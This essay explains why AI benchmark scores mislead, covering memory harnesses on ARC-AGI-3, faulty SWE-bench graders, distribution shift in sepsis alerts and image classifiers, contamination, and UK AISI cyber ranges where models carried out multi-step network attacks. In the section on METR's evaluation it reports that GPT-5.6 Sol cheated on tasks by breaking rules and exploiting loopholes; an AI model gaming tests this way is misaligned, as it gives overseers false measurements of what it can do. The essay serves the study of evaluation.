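In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. Scores take into account how many actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, attributes the two scores to two harnesses that differ in what the model can remember.

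The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that shows why memory matters so much here. OpenAI tested an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see a record of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's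 output to about a sixth.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored better with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

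According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different developers under the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the second kind of setup because its models are trained and deployed with those features. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound for customers who will run the model that way. The 62.7% score is more relevant to customers whose own software keeps only short notes between requests.

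Comparing figures across harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's improvement over Sol on that harness is still very large, but the other 37 points in the popular comparison came from changing the harness.

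### Code that passes the tests

Coding benchmarks usually rely on automatic graders. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, contains 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code) and succeeds if the patch passes tests the model cannot see. In the original projects, a maintainer, who decides what goes into the code, also had to approve the patch.

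METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches (METR, 2026). The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released in 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know which patches were AI-written, and they approved only 68% of the human ones.

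To allow for that strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that 34% approval would count as 50%. The adjusted approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke existing code or did not solve the problem.

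The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, which the data cannot confirm. The result shows that reading a 60% score as "60% of problems solved to the maintainers' satisfaction" is too optimistic, at least for models of that period. METR also points out that the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would revise a patch after criticism. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style faults. Because of these limits, the result doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code.

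The automatic tests also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected any correct solution that used a different name. Other tests checked for features that were not in the problem description.

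The 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among those OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model struggled with them. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, and there may be more faulty ones among the problems it did not audit. Faulty problems do not always lower a score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

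METR had also looked for valid patches that were wrongly rejected, and found one for only one of 27 problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether it had rejected one that a model actually wrote. A test that can reject correct solutions doesn't change the result for a patch that is wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small, so the true share could be as high as about 19%.

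OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work, and others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Human reviewers found tests that check too little in 9.4% of all tasks, and OpenAI's automated review found them in 4.1%. Readers cannot tell from a total score how far the two kinds of error cancel out.

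### Three scores for a model that cheats

A grader also needs a rule for success by forbidden means. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From the results it estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. (OpenAI, which gave METR access to the model, had to approve the report before publication.)

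As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to the trade publication R&D World. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

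Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have completed the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have. The first assumption may be false, since a capable model can take a shortcut it doesn't need. Leaving out runs with cheating avoids both assumptions, but it removed most of the evidence about several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

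The normal rule suits a manager who would throw away any work done by cheating and wants to know how often the model delivers usable work. A good estimate of what the model could do if it stopped cheating would require more honest attempts at the long tasks than METR had.

### Budgets and repeated runs

Evaluators also fix how much an agent may spend. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler for about $20,000. Repeating that for hundreds of tasks would be too expensive, so benchmarks run on small budgets. A low score may therefore mean only that the agent ran out of money or time.

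"Budget" covers several limits, including reasoning effort and total cost, and capping effort to save money can raise the cost and lower the score. On the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7% and reduced the total cost from about $38,000 to $26,000.

The number of attempts is another fixed condition. An airline that processes refunds all day needs the agent to succeed again and again. At 90% per run, with independent runs, the chance of eight successes out of eight is

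0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

To reach a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed in 0.9^(1/8), or about 98.7%, of single runs.

The 43% depends on every task being equally hard for the agent. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 90%, but on a randomly chosen task its chance of eight successes is

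0.5 × 1⁸ + 0.5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.58

If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, the figure is 90%. The same average is therefore compatible with anything from 43% to 90%. The pattern also matters in use. If one kind of request always fails, an airline can send those requests to its staff, but it can't do this when failures are scattered at random.

Repeated runs make results look more reliable than they are if everything else stays the same. Bean and colleagues ran each simulated patient ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the course of action was right every time or wrong every time. Real participants varied much more. An evaluator who relied on the simulated patients would have concluded that the outcome depended almost entirely on the scenario and the model, when it also depended heavily on the person.

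The problem is worse for long and expensive tasks. Kapoor and colleagues note that in their open-world evaluations, two runs of the same agent can differ more than two different agents do. They recommend that evaluators report the success rate for a given budget alongside the best result, if they can afford enough runs to estimate that rate.

### Whether scores would still be comparable

Holding conditions constant makes scores comparable, which is a good reason for evaluators to do it. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness for this reason, and METR says its findings are not an argument against using benchmarks to compare models.

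The ranking can reverse under other conditions, though. Suppose model A scores 80% on a minimal harness and 85% on its developer's harness, while model B scores 60% and 95%. Both comparisons are fair in the sense that the models face the same rule, but A leads on the minimal harness and B leads when each model uses its developer's harness. OpenAI's experiment makes such reversals plausible, because a harness that discards private reasoning will do the most harm to models trained to rely on it. The experiment does not show how common reversals are, since OpenAI tested only its own model.

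Testing models under the same conditions does not remove every other influence on their ranking. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the public Open LLM Leaderboard. Information about who had submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation relevant to its rank, more than the model's architecture did. Some of that 9% may reflect real differences in how well contributors trained their models, rather than error. Conditions also change over time. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, according to its page on the benchmark, so its scores from before and after that date reflect different harnesses as well as different models.

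Evaluators can vary conditions and still compare models by testing every model under every combination of conditions. Three kinds of user, two harnesses and three budgets require 18 sets of runs per model. Evaluators can apply different graders to the same runs, as METR did with Sol, so extra graders require no extra runs. Varying one condition at a time from a common starting point would take only six sets, but it can miss interactions between conditions. For example, varying Astra's reasoning effort moved its score by 45 points on the Standard harness but only about three on the Provider Adapter, so someone who tested only the Provider Adapter would have concluded that effort hardly matters.

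## Test samples that differ from the cases met in use

An evaluator can vary the user, the harness and the budget and still give every model the same tasks. If real users bring different tasks, or the same ones in different proportions, the score will be a poor predictor of performance in use, however realistic the other test conditions were. Hospitals have published more evidence on this than airlines, so this section uses a sepsis alert as its example. The alert program reads patients' records and warns staff when someone seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

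### One distribution for training, testing and use

Suppose developers train the alert on a random nine tenths of a hospital's past records and test it on the rest. The test error is a good estimate of the error on future patients if all the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is a separate draw from the same distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write that the inference from a low test error to good performance on future cases "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning".

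The random split makes the test records resemble the training records, but next year's patients, or another hospital's, may differ from both. If the model has learned a quirk of this hospital's records, that quirk also appears in the test records and raises the model's score.

Let x be what the alert sees (pulse, temperature, laboratory results) and y the truth (sepsis or no sepsis). Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

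p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The standard names for distribution shift depend on which factor changes:

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, p(x) | The chance of sepsis given the readings | The alert moves to a hospital with older patients |
| Label shift | How common sepsis is, p(y) | What septic and other patients look like | The alert moves to a hospital with fewer severe infections |
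| Concept shift | The chance of sepsis given the readings | Possibly the mix of inputs | Doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis |
| Unseen classes | The list of possible labels | Possibly everything about the old classes | A new disease arrives that the program has no label for |

Label shift alone can make an alert much less useful. Suppose a program catches 60% of septic patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. About 31% of its alerts are correct if 7% of patients have sepsis, but only about 11% are correct if 2% have it, even though the program's detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

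Under covariate shift, an evaluator can correct the test result by weighting each test case by p_use(x)/p_test(x), the frequency of such cases in use divided by their frequency in the test. The airline did this when it reweighted its pass rates for refunds and group bookings. Reweighting can't correct for kinds of cases that the test left out. It also fails under concept shift because the old labels no longer apply, so someone has to label new cases. Real changes usually combine several types of shift.

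### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that became the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images for it by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period. Paid online workers then followed the original instructions to pick out the ones that showed a named object. They also built a smaller test set in the same way for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes.

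All the models did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The model that led on the original ImageNet test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the lower scores on their new ImageNet test. Sampling error, at about one point either way, was too small to account for the drop. Overfitting to the original test was plausible, since researchers had been tuning models on it for almost a decade, but it should have made the newest models lose the most. They lost slightly less than the old ones, with each extra point on the original test corresponding to about 1.1 points on the new one. That left a difference between the two test distributions as the leading explanation, although overfitting that lowered every model's score equally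 would also fit the data.

A further experiment showed how easily the distribution of test images can change. For each photograph, the researchers knew what share of workers had selected it as showing the object. They used three different rules for this share to assemble three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower with the rule that imitated ImageNet most closely, 3.2 points lower with images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher with the most frequently selected images. The choice of rule changed accuracy by about as much as the difference between the best and worst neural networks of the preceding years.

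In 2020, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a bias in the closest imitation. Only about ten workers judged each image, so the measured share who accepted its label was noisy, and the new pool contained more hard images than ImageNet did. Some hard images therefore entered the test set because their measured share was too high by chance. After correcting for this, they estimated that only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The drop therefore mostly reflects harder images that no one had intended to include. It does not predict how a 2026 model would perform, but the stable ranking of models became the basis of a broader argument about distribution shift, discussed below.

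### A sepsis alert in several hospitals

Epic, which makes hospital records software, had supplied a sepsis alert to hundreds of US hospitals before its performance was poor in an outside test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the alert on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The alert's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The alert flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to a digest by the consultancy Patient Safety Solutions, and 12% of its positive results were correct.

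Distribution shift may explain only part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's, because the two sides defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a member of the study team, who said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The alert also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a good score may partly have reflected what staff knew.

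Comparing hospitals under a single definition gives cleaner evidence of shift. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The original alert's performance varied widely by site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84.

Epic had released a second version in 2022, and it beat the first at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. This time the results were close to those from Epic's own tests, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. However, all four health systems had first fine-tuned the new version on their own past patients, which made the training cases more like the cases met in use. The study therefore can't show how the new version performs without local fine-tuning. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new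 version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

An alert threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another, even if the model has a good AUROC at both. To catch 60% of the septic patients it scored, the new version needed an alert threshold of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more septic patients. When the threshold was set to catch 60% at each site, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% to 26% across sites.

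The alert gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study's researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. In Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all septic cases. An alert that catches 60% of the remaining 69.9% catches about 42% of all septic patients before onset.

### Equal test scores, unequal performance elsewhere

Differences between test and deployment also make it harder to choose a model. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays that used chest tubes as a cue, though doctors insert these tubes after diagnosis. Suppose that every collapsed lung in a dataset has a tube and no healthy lung does. A model that detects the collapse itself and a model that detects only the tube would both score 100%. Among untreated patients,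 the first would find every collapsed lung and the second would find none. The test can't distinguish the two models because the tube and the disease always appear together in its data.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point. Models in a group scored almost the same on the ordinary test but diverged on stress tests, sets of cases chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way. For example, models that detected eye disease equally well on ordinary test photographs performed differently on photographs from a type of camera not used in training.

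Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many models to detect tumours on tissue slides from breast-cancer patients at several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Models that scored 95% on slides like those in training scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on slides from the new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but randomly altering the training images reduced it.

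Developers can try to choose a model that avoids shortcuts by testing models on groups of cases where the shortcut fails, but they often have few such cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting image classifiers that rely on shortcuts. The corrected models were much more accurate on the validation data used to choose settings than on the final test. On the more complex datasets, choosing settings by validation accuracy sometimes led to the wrong ones. In all but one dataset, only two images represented the minority groups. A model that guesses between two classes gets both images right one time in four. If developers try 20 settings and each amounts to an independent guess, the chance that at least one gets both right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%.

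Newer models that process both images and text also use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two of them, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on images with misleading cues. As the variety of misleading cues in training grew, both models improved on images with kinds of cue not used in training, but did worse on ordinary images. This suggests shortcuts had accounted for some of their accuracy on ordinary images. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the result doesn't show how much the largest models rely on shortcuts.

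### Classes that nobody listed

A classifier that must pick from a fixed list of labels will always be wrong about something that isn't on the list. Dietterich worked on a system that identified freshwater insects to monitor pollution in streams. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the classifier identified about 90% of these correctly. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net dipped in a stream also brings up leaves and rubbish. If a fifth of the catch isn't on the list, accuracy can't exceed 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until it could recognise unlisted specimens.

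The classifier's stated confidence is a poor guide because of how most neural networks compute it. The network gives each class k a score ℓₖ, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The probabilities sum to 1 over the listed classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits. With three classes, a familiar insect with logits of 8, 3 and 3 and an unfamiliar one with logits of 2, −3 and −3 both get a top probability of about 98.7%. The largest logit is different for each, 8 for the familiar insect and 2 for the unfamiliar one, and Dietterich reports that it detects new classes better than the probabilities do.

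This method detects missing familiar features but not new ones. An elephant with wings would still count as an elephant, while an ordinary elephant half hidden by a tree might look new. In tests on large image collections, the largest logit separated new classes from known ones with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.91. Dietterich expects models trained on very broad data to do better because they have features for far more of the world.

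Scheirer and colleagues formalised the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They defined open space, O, as the region far from any training example, and measured how much of what a classifier accepts as a given class lies there:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts x and 0 otherwise, and S is a large region that contains both the training examples and the open space around them. Suppose S is a disc of radius 10, the examples of a class fill a disc of radius 1, and the classifier accepts everything on one side of a line through the centre of S. It accepts an area of 50π, of which the examples occupy π, so 98% of what it accepts is open space. Scheirer and colleagues proposed training classifiers to minimise this quantity together with ordinary error. A classifier trained this way accepts only a limited region around its examples, but it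 will still misclassify a new insect that closely resembles a known one.

Language models can answer in their own words, so they have to choose from listed labels only when the task is multiple choice. They still have to notice when a situation is new. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to study how AI systems cope with new situations. Some teams devised novelties, such as a changed rule in Monopoly, and others built agents that had to play without knowing what would change. Evaluators measured whether an agent detected the change and how well it performed before and after. The difference in performance is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a new rule may make the game harder for every player.

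The computer scientist Mayank Kejriwal and his co-authors later proposed three levels of ability to handle unexpected events, as Cohen explains in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* A weak system detects an unexpected event, a semi-strong one can also characterise it, and a strong one adapts in real time. They want a separate team to write the tests and keep them secret from the developers. Kejriwal says that DARPA has used similar practices but that they are neither widespread nor strict enough.

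### When test scores predict performance elsewhere

The best counterargument is that models with higher scores on the original test usually also do better on shifted cases. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on cases like those in training and on cases from another distribution. Across a wide range of shifts, the two accuracies fell almost exactly on a line, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". The linear fit explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the new ImageNet test and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years. The pattern held across old and new methods, training times and amounts of data.

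Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A model with skill s classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy on the whole test is then

a = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If we apply the inverse of Φ to the accuracies on two tests, each becomes a linear function of s, so each is also a linear function of the other. When the second test is harder but its difficulties have the same spread, the relation is

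Φ⁻¹(a_new) = Φ⁻¹(a_old) − c

with a single constant c for all models. Setting c to 0.35 comes close to the actual ImageNet results:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy, calculated | New accuracy, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.6% | 72.2% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |

The value of c comes from the same data, so the match illustrates the model but does not confirm it. The model also assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers. This assumption fails when one classifier uses the lung and another uses the tube.

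Such a line would be very useful to a hospital choosing between two alerts, since the one that did better on the test would probably also do better on its wards. To predict how well that alert will perform there, the hospital would also need to know where the line lies, which requires testing several models on labelled cases from the new setting.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

This line of research raised doubts about whether shortcuts matter much. Researchers had developed many training methods to stop models from relying on them, but *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that careful ordinary training matched the best of these methods across seven image datasets.

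Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of these benchmarks do not test whether models avoid shortcuts. A shift must make a shortcut harmful to show that a model relies on it. They derive conditions for this and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line, so they conclude that these datasets are misspecified.

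A small calculation with the X-ray example shows why. Suppose examining the lung gives the right answer 80% of the time, and looking for a tube gives it 95% of the time on the original test and r of the time in use. A model that looks for the tube in a share w of cases has

test accuracy = 0.80 + 0.15w

accuracy in use = 0.80 + (r − 0.80)w

If r is 85%, models that rely more on the tube as a shortcut score higher both on the test and in use, so the points form a rising line. If r is 50%, as it might be where many patients have not yet been treated, each point gained on the test comes with a loss of two points in use. A benchmark that contains only the first kind of shift would not reveal this loss.

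The average over a shifted test set can also hide groups of samples on which models with higher accuracy on the original data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for such groups and found some that made up more than half of the shifted test set. Within them, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the group fell as low as about −0.9. On chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. If a new model gained ten points on 60% of patients and lost five on the other 40%, its average would still rise by four points.

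A search designed to find reversals will turn up some by chance, so finding them proves little. But chance is a less likely explanation for the reversal in patients with pleural conditions, because doctors would recognise them as a group. Reversals can also have causes other than shortcuts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when models memorise wrong labels in data with many irrelevant features, higher test accuracy can go with lower accuracy on other data, and larger models can make this worse.

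Miller and colleagues showed that model rankings hold under many shifts, and they reported exceptions, including the tissue slides. Their critics showed that stable rankings on a standard benchmark do not establish that models are safe from shortcuts that fail in use. These limited findings are compatible, and which one matters more to a hospital depends on whether its patients are only harder to diagnose or differ in a way that makes a shortcut from testing fail. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and Koyejo also found shortcuts in a collection of two million online comments, but that setting is still very different from an agent handling refunds.

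Hospitals might hope to detect the problem using their many unlabelled patient records. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its outputs alone. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail on groups defined by strong shortcuts. These are the cases where a hospital would most need them. The methods worked much better on groups without strong shortcuts, with an average rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy of 0.64 to 0.79 on one collection of pictures.

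### Leaked and ageing test sets

A fixed sample can also become unfair after publication. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. If a model has memorised 20% of the test and can solve 70% of unfamiliar questions, it scores 20% + 0.8 × 70%, or 76%. Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of reuse had distorted ImageNet rankings, but the image classifiers they tested learned from a fixed training set, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of web text, where benchmark questions circulate.

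In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) cite an audit in which GPT-4 was shown questions from the MMLU knowledge test with one answer option hidden, and guessed that option in 57% of cases. They also point out that question selection can distort a comparison. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, kept only questions that five particular models had failed. A new model of equal ability would score higher than those five only because it had not been used to filter the questions. Wohnig and colleagues propose secret questions, with some replaced in every round, and are building a platform to provide them, so they have an interest in the idea's success. Secrecy would keep answers out of training data, but it would not make the questions more like the cases met in use.

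Test sets can also become outdated even if their contents haven't leaked. Recht and colleagues took their new photographs from the same period as the originals because cars and mobile phones had changed so much over the decade. This made the comparison with the old test fair, but neither set could measure how well the models recognised the phones people carried in 2019.

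## Test environments that leave out parts of the real setting

Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that they can inspect and reset, or in a simulator, a program that imitates the real setting. An airline's agent, for example, would work on a copy of the booking database. To predict live performance from the result, the airline has to assume that the parts missing from the copy make no difference, that the agent acts in the test as it would in use, and that the sandbox is sealed off from the outside world.

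### What a sandbox removes

When an agent is tested on a copy of a booking database, nobody else is buying seats. A deployed agent may find the last seat on a flight and lose it to another customer while it is still asking for a passport number. A supervisor may interrupt with new instructions, the payment service may go down, or the airline may change its fare rules overnight. Some customers also try to deceive the agent, and if one of them finds a story that gets an undeserved refund, others will start telling it too. Kapoor and colleagues write that sandboxes can approximate this messiness but cannot fully replicate it.

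A sandbox also lets the evaluator undo everything, just as a pilot shot down in simulated air combat can fly again. Suppose the airline's agent cancels the wrong booking in 4% of tasks, then notices and restores it in three quarters of those cases. A grader that looks only at the final state of the database will fail 1% of the tasks. If another customer has taken the seat in half of the cases where a live agent tries to restore a booking, the failure rate in use is

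1% + 0.5 × 3% = 2.5%

The agent makes the same mistakes in both settings, but more of them become permanent in use.

Leaving out parts of the real setting can also make a test harder. A deployed agent that is unsure which booking to cancel could ask a colleague, but most sandboxes don't include colleagues.

### Attacks on networks that nobody defends

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they can carry out cyberattacks. In simpler tests, a model has to find one weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticised these tests for being too simple and representing defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack over many steps.

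One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

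The test networks had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not tell from the test whether it could attack well-defended ones.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose a security team has a chance d of catching the attacker at each of the 32 steps, independently. An attacker that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time then succeeds with probability

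0.6 × (1 − d)³²

This is about 44% if d is 1% and about 12% if d is 5%. The range has no security team, so its results contain no information about d. The model might also behave more cautiously if alarms had consequences, in which case d would depend on the model as well as the defenders.

A failure on a range can be just as hard to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built to test attacks on industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A month later, a newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

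### A harder range, and what it still lacked

By December 2026, AISI had tested models on a much better protected network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range, called Zero Energy, as a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on its machines, and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

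The hardened range answered part of the question left open in April, because strong security settings alone did not stop the newest models. It still had no security team, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack. Other differences from a real company had mixed effects:

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| No security team or incident response | Easier |
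| A Windows security feature turned off for technical reasons | Easier |
| A misconfigured router that gave the models a better start than intended | Easier |
| No outdated systems left over from earlier years | Harder |
| No real users | Unclear: users make mistakes, but they also notice things |
| No cloud services | Unclear |

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to bypass its safeguards and get forbidden cyber assistance, so a member of the public would not have the same model as AISI.

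According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", while Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. These statements are compatible because the first concerns the models' ability on this kind of network and the second concerns their success rate against real companies. A bigger budget, better software around the model or human help could all improve on the test result, but a good security team could push the success rate against a real company below it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that a success establishes that a system has an ability, but not how well that ability will carry over to another context.

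Haigh also considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of real UK company networks on their own. His reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, was that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He was drawing on his agency's knowledge of British companies, which came from outside the test.

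### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Leaving parts of the real setting out of a test also matters when there is no attacker. In the late 2010s, Google developed a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The system had matched specialists on existing photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied what happened when nurses used it in 11 clinics in Thailand.

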